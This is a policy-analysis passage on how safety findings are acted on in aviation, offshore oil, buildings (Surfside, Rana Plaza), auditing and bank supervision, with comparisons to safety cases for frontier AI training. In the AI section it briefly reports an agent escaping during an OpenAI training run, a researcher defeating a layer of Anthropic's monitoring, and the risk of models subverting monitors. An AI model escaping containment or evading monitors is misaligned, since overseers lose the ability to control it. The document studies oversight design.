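Haddon-Cave also found it hard to work out who had been responsible for what. Committees and working parties shared the decisions, and power over budgets had moved away from the people who knew the aircraft. He made 84 recommendations, many to clarify responsibility, and the government accepted nearly all of them.

One remedy was the *duty holder*, a named officer personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. (Offshore, the same term means the company that operates or owns the installation.) In the RAF, the chain of duty holders runs from station commanders up to the head of the service. A duty holder who can't reduce a risk to a tolerable level has to pass it up the chain, and can suspend flying in the meantime.

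If this system had existed in 2004, someone would have had to present the open hazards to a particular officer, who could have ordered a repair, grounded the aircraft or accepted the risk in her own name. She could still have decided wrongly about H73, but she would have had a strong personal reason to read the reports, which a member of one committee among dozens does not have.

Naming one person to answer for a risk has its own difficulties. An officer who doesn't control the repair budget can only ground aircraft or ask for money. Some duty holders may also prefer not to hear about a problem they would then be responsible for, which is a reason to have somebody else check.

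That is the job of the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up as a result of the review. The defence secretary described its creation to Parliament in December 2009 (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The authority sets the safety rules for military flying and audits compliance, separately from the officers who run operations. It is still part of the Ministry of Defence, so it is less independent of the operator than the HSE is of an oil company.

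### Safety cases for AI training runs

AI developers have adopted parts of this method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as at an early stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Development here includes training, so a developer would need a safety argument well before it had a product to launch.

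In their plans, the companies have mostly kept the decision internal. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison published on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's Risk Reports now serve a similar purpose. Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review and approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold.

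In September 2026, OpenAI paused training because an agent had escaped. The same month, it proposed that safety cases be required before frontier training runs continue. The developer would naturally write the safety case, as operators do offshore, because only the developer's staff know enough about the run. If OpenAI applied its existing rules, the Safety Advisory Group would review the case, and the chief executive or his designee would decide whether to accept it.

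This would be closer to the Nimrod arrangement than to the offshore one, because the organisation that wants to continue would also judge the argument for continuing. Outside reviewers such as METR or Apollo could improve the review if they read the evidence themselves rather than the developer's summary. Acceptance by an outsider would need a regulator with the power to refuse permission, and none of the frontier AI laws in the EU, Illinois, California or New York requires developers to get such permission before training continues.

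| Question | Offshore installations | RAF aircraft since the review | A training run under OpenAI's existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding? | The operator. The regulator examines the safety case. | The duty holder. | The Safety Advisory Group. |
| Who must answer it, and by when? | The operator, by revising the case when circumstances change. A full review is due at least every five years. | The duty holder, who must reduce the risk or pass it up the chain. | OpenAI must review safeguards that appear to be failing, without a deadline. |
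| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | The operator may reject a remedy if its case still satisfies the regulator without it. | The duty holder may accept a tolerable risk and answers for it personally. | The chief executive or his designee may accept the remaining risk. |
| Who can stop the activity? | The operator and the regulator. | The duty holder and more senior officers. | The chief executive or his designee, and the board. |
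| Who checks the repair? | Independent verifiers, for critical equipment, and the regulator's inspectors. | The Military Aviation Authority, through its audits. | The Safety Advisory Group, using evidence from staff and invited outsiders. |
| Who outside learns of it? | The regulator. The public does not normally see the safety case. | The Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the ministry. | Nobody, unless OpenAI publishes the case or a law requires disclosure. |

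If a regulator made the final decision, speed would be a problem. The HSE took up to two years to accept the first offshore safety cases after it received the drafts. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, and at that rate six generations would pass in two years. Without a large technical staff and continuous access, a regulator for training runs would have to either delay every run or accept cases it had not properly read.

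A model in training also gains capabilities while the regulator is reading its safety case, so a case that was sound in the first week may be out of date by the sixth, much as the gas plant made Piper Alpha's fire plans out of date. A workable rule would probably have to specify in advance which changes require a new case, such as a jump in hacking ability or the first use of tools with internet access.

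The evidence for an AI safety case is also weaker. Occidental's engineers could estimate how long steel would survive in a gas fire, and they were roughly right, but nobody can yet estimate with similar confidence how likely a model is to subvert its monitors. A safety case for a training run would therefore have to rely more on containment and monitoring, which outsiders can attack and test.

This could be the proposal's most useful feature for outside assessors. If Anthropic's permission to continue training had depended on the layer of monitoring that David Rein defeated in March, the company would have had to repair that layer or find another argument. Whether training stopped in the meantime would have depended on who had the power to withdraw acceptance.

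## Engineers' warnings at Champlain Towers and Rana Plaza

An offshore operator must keep to a safety case that a regulator has accepted, but most buildings need official approval only when they are new. After that, an engineer who finds a serious defect usually reports it to the client, who decides what to do. Part of Champlain Towers South, a block of 136 flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in June 2021 and killed 98 people, less than three years after an engineer had reported major structural damage. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, which housed clothing factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, a day after an engineer had advised evacuating it.

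The owners in Surfside were arguing about a building that many of them lived in, and few believed it was dangerous. Many of the workers at Rana Plaza were afraid to go in but had no say in the decision.

### The 2018 report

Miami-Dade County required an inspection and a new safety certificate for any building that turned 40. Champlain Towers South dated from 1981, so its deadline was 2021. The condominium association, through which the owners ran the building, started early and hired the engineering firm Morabito Consultants, which reported on 8 October 2018.

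Much of the nine-page report covers leaking windows, cracked balcony tiles, stucco and missing hooks for window washers, so a hurried reader could have mistaken it for a maintenance list. The most serious finding, on page seven, was that the waterproofing under the pool deck had failed and was causing "major structural damage" to the concrete slab below. The engineers warned that the damage would grow exponentially unless the association replaced the waterproofing soon. The designers had made the deck flat, so rainwater sat on it until it evaporated. In the garage underneath, the engineers saw cracked concrete, exposed and deteriorating steel, and earlier repairs that were failing. They recommended replacing the damaged slabs entirely.

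The report set no deadline. It asked for most of the concrete repairs "in a timely fashion" and warned that work on the deck would be extremely expensive and disruptive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report showed 'major' damage before Florida condo collapse* points out that the report did not warn of imminent danger. The report's closing paragraph also calls the building by the wrong name.

### "Very good shape"

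On 13 November a resident, Chouela (2018), emailed the report to Ross Prieto, the town's building official. Two days later Prieto attended a meeting of the association. According to the minutes, quoted in NPR's *Surfside official told residents their building was safe, despite engineer's warning*, he had reviewed the structural report and the building appeared to be "in very good shape". After the collapse he told the Miami Herald that he did not remember reading the report, according to NPR's *The Warnings Were Mounting At A Florida Condo* (2021).

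Prieto's emails from that week suggest one explanation. He praised the association for starting its review three years early and wished other buildings would do the same. An official who sees owners hire an engineer before they have to may well assume they will follow the engineer's advice. But his reassurance let anyone who later thought the repairs too expensive cite a public official against the engineer.

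NPR found that the town's building code let officials demand repairs within 150 days. If Prieto had made that demand on the day he received the report, the deadline would have been in April 2019, more than two years before the collapse. NPR found no sign that anyone at the town urged a quick response to the structural damage.

The town did enforce smaller rules, with deadlines and threats of fines. It ordered the association to change its lighting to protect nesting turtles, trim a hedge and replace an exit light. The deadline for the exit light was 25 June 2021, the day after the collapse. An inspector can see at once whether a light works, and replacing one costs little. To order the owners to dig up their pool deck, the town would have had to rely on an engineer's judgement and justify a bill of millions of dollars.

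### Three years of argument about money

At Champlain Towers, the outside engineer found damage, and both the association and the town received the finding. The process stalled at the third step, the order to act. The association's board members were volunteers, and they needed money for repairs from the owners who had elected them.

The first estimate was about $9 million. The Independent's *Florida condo residents' squabble dragged out plans for repairs*, a Washington Post article based on the association's records, reports that five of the board's seven members later resigned within two weeks in the autumn of 2019. The president, Anette Goldstein, complained in her resignation letter that the board would work for months in one direction and then face objections at the last minute. Some of those who had resigned later came back.

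By April 2021 the estimate had risen to $16.2 million, partly because the engineers had found more damage and partly because the board had added other work. The association had about $700,000 in cash for the project, and the owners had voted to put nothing into their reserves that year. Jean Wodnicki, by then the president, told the owners that the concrete was deteriorating faster.

On 13 April the board voted unanimously for a $15 million special assessment, a one-off charge on the owners that averaged about $110,000 per flat. One couple owed $80,000 for a one-bedroom flat, spread over more than a decade. Dozens of residents had signed a letter questioning the details and asking for a lower charge, because they could not afford a doubling of their monthly dues.

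These objections were reasonable if the building was merely shabby. Max Friedman, a former board member, told the Post that "nobody truly believed the building was in imminent danger". If they were right, waiting a year would only raise the bill, and an owner on a pension might sensibly prefer that to a bill she couldn't pay now. The engineers' report gave her little reason to think she was also risking her life.

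The owners also had different interests. An owner who planned to sell within three years would gain little from a new pool deck and could leave the cost to the buyer. The couple who owed $80,000 had bought their flat in mid-2019, after an interview with a board member. They told the Post that they had not known about the 2018 report.

A grand jury concluded in December 2021 that the people responsible for Champlain Towers could and should have acted in time to keep the building sound, according to the Miami-Dade State Attorney's Office's *Statement from Katherine Fernandez Rundle Regarding the Miami-Dade Grand Jury Report* (2021). The jury also wanted to stop condominium boards from waiving payments into their repair funds, Multi-Housing News' *Champlain Towers Panel Urges Building Safety Reforms* reports.

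The board hoped to open contractors' bids for the main concrete work on 8 June 2021, by which time the building had probably begun to fail.

### What the federal investigation found

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that investigates major building failures, published its technical findings in June 2026. It is still writing the final report, which will contain its recommendations.

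NIST (2026) concluded that the collapse most likely began about three weeks before the building fell, where the pool deck rested on the garage columns. An overloaded slab can crack around a column until the column punches through it. This happened at one column in early June and at a second about a week before the collapse. The surrounding slab held the deck up for a while, but the extra load then broke other connections. On 24 June the deck fell and damaged two joints at the foot of the tower. A few minutes later, the middle of the tower came down and pulled the eastern part after it.

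Most of the weakness dated from construction. In some places, the designers had given the deck less than half the strength the building code then required. The builders then set the upper steel bars about two inches below the surface instead of three-quarters of an inch and placed too few of them over the columns, which weakened the slab further. Planters that were not on the drawings added weight, as did the sand and paving the association laid in the 1990s. NIST thinks corrosion of the steel most likely used up the remaining margin of strength.

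The 2018 report had therefore identified the probable last factor in the collapse, and in the right part of the building, but not the main cause. The engineers noted that the deck was wrongly designed to be flat, but missed the more dangerous design error, which was that the deck was too weak. Morabito's firm had reviewed the original structural drawings, but its report contains no calculation of whether the deck could carry its load. The report's stated aim was to document needed repairs, and a badly designed slab can look sound until it cracks.

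It is uncertain whether the planned repairs would have saved Champlain Towers. The plan was to strip the deck, mend the concrete, add a sloping layer of new concrete, and lay fresh paving on sand. That would have slowed the corrosion but put a lot of weight back on a slab that had never been strong enough. But workers who opened up the deck might have noticed the missing steel, and an engineer designing the new layer would have had a reason to check how much weight the slab could bear.

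Another engineer, Greg Batista, says in FOX 13 News' *Surfside condo collapse* that he inspected a leaking planter at Champlain Towers in 2017 and immediately called it a structural problem. He said this after the collapse, when the problem was easier to recognize.

More warning signs appeared in the three weeks before the collapse, but no assessor was there to report them. Witnesses told NIST that a gate beside the pool deck had jammed because one side had dropped by up to half an inch, and that a week before the collapse the drop was about an inch. A long crack had opened in a planter wall that was undamaged in a photograph from 14 months earlier. Water began to run down all four sides of one garage column. An engineer who knew all of this would probably have realised that the deck was moving, but to the people who saw it, each sign looked like a routine maintenance problem. NPR reports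 that the town had demanded repairs to a poolside gate only weeks before the collapse. If it was the same gate, those repairs would have addressed only a symptom of the deck's movement.

### Florida's inspection law

Florida's legislature responded in 2022 with a law covering condominium buildings of three or more storeys. The Real Deal's *DeSantis signs condo safety bills on collapse anniversary* (2025) describes its two main requirements. An association must have the building inspected when it turns 30 and every ten years after that. It must also commission a reserve study, which estimates how much it needs to save for major structural repairs, and then save that amount.

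The inspection has two phases. In the first, an architect or engineer looks for signs of substantial structural deterioration. If there are any, a more detailed second phase follows, and the local authority receives the report. Under City of Lakeland guidance, associations must begin the repairs within 365 days after the authority receives it, and the city can prohibit occupancy if they don't. City of St. Augustine Beach's *Condo Milestone Inspections* sets a shorter limit of 180 days, which can be extended to 365 if an engineer or architect supports it.

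Under a one-year rule, the owners of Champlain Towers South would have had to start repairs by November 2019, 19 months before the collapse. The board would still have had to find the money, but owners who wanted a smaller bill could not have delayed repairs by prolonging the argument. The law also requires an association to send its owners a summary of the inspection, and a seller to give it to a buyer, so the couple who bought in 2019 would have known the inspection's findings when they bought.

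Florida's inspection law has two gaps. Its deadline is for starting repairs, and an association can start with the wrong part of the building. At Champlain Towers South, contractors were already working on the roof when the deck failed. The second and more serious gap is in the scope of the inspection. The Florida Legislature's *Mandatory structural inspections for condominium and cooperative buildings* (2026) calls structural integrity paramount throughout a building's life, but specifies that the inspection is not meant to determine whether the building complies with the building code. An inspector could therefore meet all the law's requirements and still miss the kind of design weakness that NIST considers the main cause of the Surfside collapse.

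Owners bore the cost, much of it at once. Associations that had skipped their reserve payments for decades had to make up the difference, and AP (2026) reports that the fees surprised some residents. WGCU (2025) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis called the laws "well intentioned" but said people were asking whether they could afford to stay in their homes.

In 2025 both chambers of Florida's legislature unanimously passed a bill that relaxed the financial rules for condo associations. It gave them another year to complete their reserve studies, according to Florida Politics' *Gov. DeSantis signs latest condo package aimed at addressing funding concerns*. The Miami Herald reports that associations may now also borrow to fund their reserves, and may pause contributions for up to two years while they make urgent repairs that an inspection has identified.

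The pause seems sensible, since paying to fix the garage now does more for safety than saving for a roof in 2040. Borrowing is riskier because it lets current owners leave part of the cost to later ones, as the owners in Surfside did for years. The same bill requires local governments to set a deadline for starting repairs, which had been optional, according to FAIA's *Milestone Inspections* (2025), a summary by an association of insurance agents.

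A judge approved a settlement of more than $1 billion for the victims in Surfside, about 60 times the estimated cost of the repairs.

### The day before Rana Plaza collapsed

The owner of Rana Plaza, Sohel Rana, had built it for shops and offices and had added several of its eight storeys without proper permission. By 2013 it held five clothing factories, with thousands of workers, heavy machines and large generators on the upper floors.

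On Tuesday 23 April, cracks appeared in the pillars and walls, and the workers left the building. An engineer, Abdur Razzaque Khan, inspected the cracks and said the building was unsafe and should stay empty. Rana told reporters that the damage was minor. A local government official who visited, and who was not an engineer, also played down the danger. A bank with a branch on a lower floor kept its staff away the next day because of the warning.

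The factories at Rana Plaza opened on Wednesday morning. Many of the workers gathered outside were unwilling to go in, but managers ordered them to their machines. Survivors said some managers had threatened to withhold a month's pay. Shortly before nine o'clock the power failed and the generators started, and the building collapsed within minutes.

Unlike Morabito in his report, this engineer said the danger was immediate and gave an instruction anyone could follow, and the managers had his advice within hours. But he could only advise. The factory managers had orders to deliver to foreign brands and would have lost money each day they stayed closed. The bank's managers heard the same warning and had much less to lose from closing one branch for a day.

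The garment workers at Rana Plaza couldn't refuse as a group to go in because none of the five factories had a trade union. A worker who stayed outside alone risked losing a month's wages, and the owner and an official had told her that the building was fine.

Khan was not independent either. The police later arrested him on suspicion of helping Rana add the illegal floors. His advice was still right, but he may have been in a poor position to insist on it. Auditors working for foreign brands had also inspected two of the building's factories for working conditions, but their audits did not cover whether the structure was sound.

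### How the Accord made findings binding

Bangladesh already had building rules and inspectors, and Rana had evaded them. Unions and campaigners therefore turned to the foreign brands, which had more power over the factories than the government did. In May 2013 the first companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the contract covered about 1,600 factories with roughly two million workers.

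The factories did not sign it. The brands promised the unions how they would treat their suppliers, and a committee with equal numbers from each side, chaired by the International Labour Organization, oversaw the work. A finding led to a repair in five steps:

1. Engineers who worked for the Accord, and not for any brand or factory, inspected the building. They had to report within two weeks to the managers, the workers' representatives, the brands and the unions.
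2. The factory agreed a repair plan with deadlines. The Accord published the inspection report and the plan within six weeks.
3. The brands had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable, for example through loans, joint investment, better prices or direct payment. They also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for the first two years.
4. If the engineers found a severe and immediate danger, they told everyone concerned at once, and a government review panel could have the building closed. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed to be unsafe, without losing pay. During closures for repairs, the factory had to go on paying them for up to six months.
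5. If a factory refused to take part or to make the repairs, it got a warning. If it still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.

The last step worked because the brands acted together. Suppose a factory makes a profit of $500,000 a year and needs repairs costing $300,000. If one brand that buys a tenth of its output threatens to leave, the factory stands to lose about $50,000 a year and may accept that loss rather than make the repairs. If brands that buy 80% of its output must all leave unless it makes the repairs, it stands to lose about $400,000 in the first year, which is more than the repairs would cost.

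The unions could also enforce the contract against the brands through arbitration that a court in the brand's home country would uphold. In 2016 they brought cases against two companies for failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time or help make the repairs affordable. Both companies settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with their assessors in 2026 give no such third party the power to insist on a repair. In an AI equivalent of the Accord, a developer's largest customers would promise to leave if the developer ignored a serious finding, and someone would be entitled to sue them if they stayed.

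### Repairs and objections

The first round of inspections ended in autumn 2014. The engineers had visited about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, including some in every factory. Fewer than 20 buildings were so weak that the engineers recommended stopping work at once. More than 100 others had to reduce the weight on their floors immediately.

When the first Accord expired in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from those inspections. By the spring of 2020 the figure was above 90%. These percentages overstate progress, because removing a lock from a fire exit and strengthening a column count equally as one repair. In 2018 fewer than 200 factories had finished everything on their lists, and many of the unfinished items were expensive, such as fire alarms, sprinklers and structural work. Still, the Accord did use its main sanction, and by 2020 it had barred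 well over 100 factories from supplying its brands.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the contract's legal force. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies stayed out of the Accord, largely because they objected to the legal liability, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance gave unions no comparable power to take brands to arbitration. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published repair plans and cut off factories that refused to make repairs. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of their repairs. Both schemes threatened factories with the loss of orders, and that threat may have been the main reason the repairs were made. But the Alliance ran alongside the Accord, while Bangladesh's factories were under international scrutiny, so its record doesn't show that brands would keep such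 a promise if unions couldn't take legal action against them.

Factory owners objected mainly to the cost of repairs, which often came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. They complained that brands demanded repairs while pushing for lower prices. The complaint was reasonable, because the promise to make repairs affordable left the form and amount of help to negotiation, and a supplier that wants next season's orders is in a weak position to ask for money. The arbitration cases suggest that some brands gave too little.

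Ministers and the manufacturers' association argued that foreign companies and unions had no right to decide which Bangladeshi factories could operate, and that national inspectors should take over. The Accord's supporters replied that those inspectors were not ready. A factory that had lost its orders went to court, and in 2018 the High Court told the Accord to leave by the end of November. After several extensions, the country's highest court approved a compromise in May 2019 that gave the Accord 281 more working days.

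The table compares the arrangement in Surfside before the collapse with the two reforms.

| Question | Champlain Towers South, 2018 to 2021 | Florida's law since 2025 | The Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding? | The association, and the town because a resident emailed the report. | The association and the local authority. | The factory, the workers' representatives, the brands and the unions. |
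| Who must answer it, and by when? | Nobody, because the town never set a deadline for the structural repairs. | The association, which must start repairs within a year at most. | The factory, through a repair plan with deadlines. |
| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | The owners could put off the repairs without giving reasons. | The association may not refuse repairs for substantial deterioration. | The factory, at the price of its orders from every brand in the Accord. |
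| Who can stop the activity? | The town, which demanded only minor repairs. | The local authority, by prohibiting occupancy. | The government, on its review panel's advice. Workers could refuse to enter. |
| Who checks the repair? | The association's engineer and the town, if the concrete work had started. | The local authority. | The Accord's engineers, on return visits. |
| Who outside learns of it? | Buyers might not. | Buyers, through the inspector's summary. | The public, within six weeks. |

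### After the Accord

On 1 June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of its board seats. This answers the objection about foreign control, and owners who help run the inspections may resist them less. However, the operators now help govern their own assessor, which the first Accord had carefully avoided.

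The brands' promises continued under a separate agreement, the International Accord, which brands and unions signed in 2021. It kept the brands' obligation to stop buying from factories that refuse repairs and the unions' right to take brands to arbitration. The signatories extended the scheme to Pakistan and renewed it in 2023. In Bangladesh, the Council inspects factories and the International Accord binds the brands. A factory that ignores a finding therefore still loses its orders, provided that the Council, whose board includes factory owners, is willing to report the finding.

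## Auditors and bank examiners in the United States

In American finance, the pressure to act on findings usually comes from a regulator, whereas a garment factory that ignores the Accord's engineers can lose its customers. If an auditor reports to a company's board that nobody is dealing with a serious illegal act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, must be told within two business days. Bank examiners work for a regulator, but Silicon Valley Bank still failed in March 2023 with 31 findings unresolved, because the supervisors who could have forced it to fix the problems were slow to do so.

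### What an auditor does about an illegal act

An outside auditor checks the yearly accounts of every company listed on an American stock exchange. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, governs what the auditor does about a likely illegal act. The auditor has to look only for illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts, but it must follow up any others it comes across. The U.S. Code sets out five steps:

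1. **Investigate.** The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, for example through fines.
2. **Tell management and the audit committee.** The auditor informs the managers and makes sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors, knows too. It may leave out only what is clearly inconsequential.
3. **Report to the board.** The auditor must do this if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard report.
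4. **Notify the SEC.** The board has one business day to do so and to give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. **Go over the board's head.** If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns must still send the report.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a company has recorded $40 million of sales that never happened, and the managers refuse to correct the accounts. If the auditor reports this to the board on Monday, the board must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the board doesn't, the auditor must do so by the end of Wednesday, so the board can delay the notice by only one day.

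Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in its report to the SEC, but the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. Once the auditor has reported to the board, it therefore risks more by withholding a report from the SEC than by sending one. Section 10A uses several of the escalation routes that GovAI's researchers list for AI assessors, and adds deadlines.

The earlier steps are looser, because the auditor must inform managers "as soon as practicable" and then judge for itself whether their response is timely. If the managers promise an internal inquiry in March and are still conducting it in June, the auditor has to decide when the delay becomes a failure to act, and it has a reason to wait if it doesn't want to lose the client.

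Congress tried to reduce this temptation with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The audit committee, not management, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems or perform its management functions. The partner in charge of the audit must hand that role to another partner after five years.

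A larger limitation is that Section 10A covers only illegal acts. If a bank legally buys far too many long-term bonds, its auditor has nothing to report to the SEC under that section.

### About five reports a year

Auditors and boards rarely reach the last two steps. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, the agency has received about five reports a year in the 29 years the requirement has existed.

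GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the early reports in *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). By May 2003 the SEC had received 29 reports, on matters such as improperly recorded revenue and undisclosed expenses. It had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating 10. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some because the company had gone out of business and others because the company had made satisfactory corrections after talking to the SEC.

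The accounting profession told GAO that reports are rare mainly because managers and boards usually act when an auditor brings them a problem. The SEC also says the requirement gives auditors leverage over management. If so, the threat of a report is usually enough to get problems corrected, and a low number of reports suggests that the requirement is working.

However, the number would also be low if auditors missed illegal acts or kept quiet about them, and there is some evidence of both. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, roughly one for every four reports it had received. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004, found that auditors revealed 14% of the frauds, employees 19% and industry regulators 16%. In some of the cases they didn't reveal, auditors may have warned the board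 in private.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often the threat of a report alone has worked, because the reports are confidential and companies have no reason to announce that they narrowly avoided one.

In 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms, proposed strengthening auditors' duties concerning illegal acts. Auditors and company leaders opposed the proposal, and the PCAOB shelved it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Shelves Rule Rewrite on Flagging Illegal Acts*. In 2026, under new leadership, the PCAOB asked the public whether to revisit the idea, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time* (2026).

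### Twelve months to make a repair in private

Audit firms also receive findings from the PCAOB, which inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. When it issues its report, the PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it found in individual audits but withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality control system, which covers matters such as how partners supervise audits and how the firm prevents its staff from holding shares in clients. These criticisms concern structural risks in the sense used here, because a badly supervised firm can get any of its audits wrong.

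The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to address the criticisms. If it succeeds, the public never sees them. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes how it decides whether a firm has succeeded. The PCAOB expects the largest firms to share a preliminary plan within 60 days. At the end of the 12 months, inspection staff consider whether the firm has made a change, whether the change addresses the criticism and is well designed, how far the firm has put it into practice, and whether it works. The PCAOB's board then decides. A firm can ask the SEC to review an adverse decision, and if the SEC doesn't overturn it, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

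The PCAOB can accept reasonable progress on remedial work that a firm could not have finished within a year, if the firm has a plan with ambitious milestones. It is stricter about repeated criticisms. Suppose inspectors find that partners sign off on audits without properly reviewing their juniors' work, and the firm responds with a training course. If inspectors make the same criticism two years later, another course probably won't be enough.

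In 2024 the PCAOB decided whether firms had dealt satisfactorily with the criticisms in 101 inspection reports, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Firms had done so for every criticism in about 66% of the reports and had failed on at least one in the rest. They had submitted an average of two draft responses and received feedback on them, so few of the failures can have happened because firms didn't know what the inspectors wanted.

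This record doesn't show how many firms would have made the same repairs without the threat of publication. The incentive is well designed, though, because a firm can avoid embarrassment by fixing the problem. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an adverse audit becomes public even if the platform repairs the breach at once, so the platform gains less from a quick repair.

The drawback is that companies may hire an auditor, and investors may rely on it, without knowing about a serious weakness. This can last much longer than a year. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008. The threat of publication also stops working once the PCAOB has published the criticisms. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* notes that publication is not a judgment on the merits of anything the firm did after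 the 12 months.

The PCAOB still applies the rule. On 1 September it released expanded versions of two older reports because the firms had not dealt with some criticisms in time (PCAOB, 2026).

### A sudden improvement in audits

The twelve-month rule applies only to criticisms that inspectors make. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether inspectors are still willing to make them. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in 2025. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the overall drop was due to chance.

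The firms may have improved, but the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post describes a suspicion that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected, but labels this speculation because the law keeps such objections secret.

The PCAOB's new leadership plans to examine a firm's system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This approach suits structural risks, but it could give the public less information, because criticisms of the system are initially private.

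### How bank examiners grade findings

Examiners from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, could respond to a weakness at Silicon Valley Bank in five ways, from mildest to most severe:

- **A matter requiring attention** is a weakness that the bank must fix within a reasonable time.
- **A matter requiring immediate attention** is more urgent. It may threaten the bank's soundness, or be an old criticism that the bank has neglected.
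- **A downgrade** lowers the bank's confidential rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can prevent a bank from buying others.
- **An informal enforcement action**, such as a memorandum of understanding, records what the bank has promised to do. It is not normally public.
- **A formal enforcement action**, such as a cease-and-desist order, is legally binding and usually public. A bank that breaches it can be fined.

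Section 10A requires an auditor to report to the SEC under certain conditions, but no comparable rule requires bank examiners to escalate from one response to the next. A bank can therefore have many open findings for a long time without facing an order.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*. It put much of the new money into long-term securities while interest rates were low.

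The danger is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5% yearly interest, and market rates then rise to 4.5%. At the new rate, the ten interest payments and the final repayment are worth

1.5 × 7.91 + 100 × 0.644 = 76

The bank loses nothing if it can hold the bond for ten years, but it loses $24 if it has to sell now to repay depositors. If such bonds make up half its assets and its capital is 8% of assets, selling them all would wipe out its capital.

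Supervisors raised related problems over the course of a year:

- **November 2021:** six findings on liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to find cash if depositors left.
- **May 2022:** three findings, on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit.
- **August 2022:** a downgrade, after which supervisors began preparing a memorandum of understanding.
- **November 2022:** a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk.

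Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, three times the average for its peers, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall* (2023). The memorandum was still unfinished at that time.

The bank's managers responded partly by changing their models. If a bank assumes that depositors will stay longer, its long-term bonds look safer, though nothing about the bonds or the depositors has changed. The Federal Reserve Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) adds that the bank removed its hedges, the contracts that protected it against rising interest rates.

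On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and California's bank regulator closed it on 10 March. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

Stronger action in November 2021 might have saved the bank, because rates were still low and it could have sold bonds or bought protection cheaply. By November 2022, its unrealised losses were about as large as its capital. By that point, an order to sell the bonds would have exposed the losses that later frightened depositors.

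### Why supervisors did not escalate sooner

The Federal Reserve (2023) called Silicon Valley Bank's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The review, led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, attributed the delay partly to a policy shift that had made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. According to the summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023), supervisors were unwilling to be hard on management even when they saw problems growing.

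The Inspector General gave a simpler explanation, that supervisors did not adjust their approach as the bank grew. The ABA Banking Journal notes that the supervisors had identified weaknesses but left the main ratings unchanged until August 2022.

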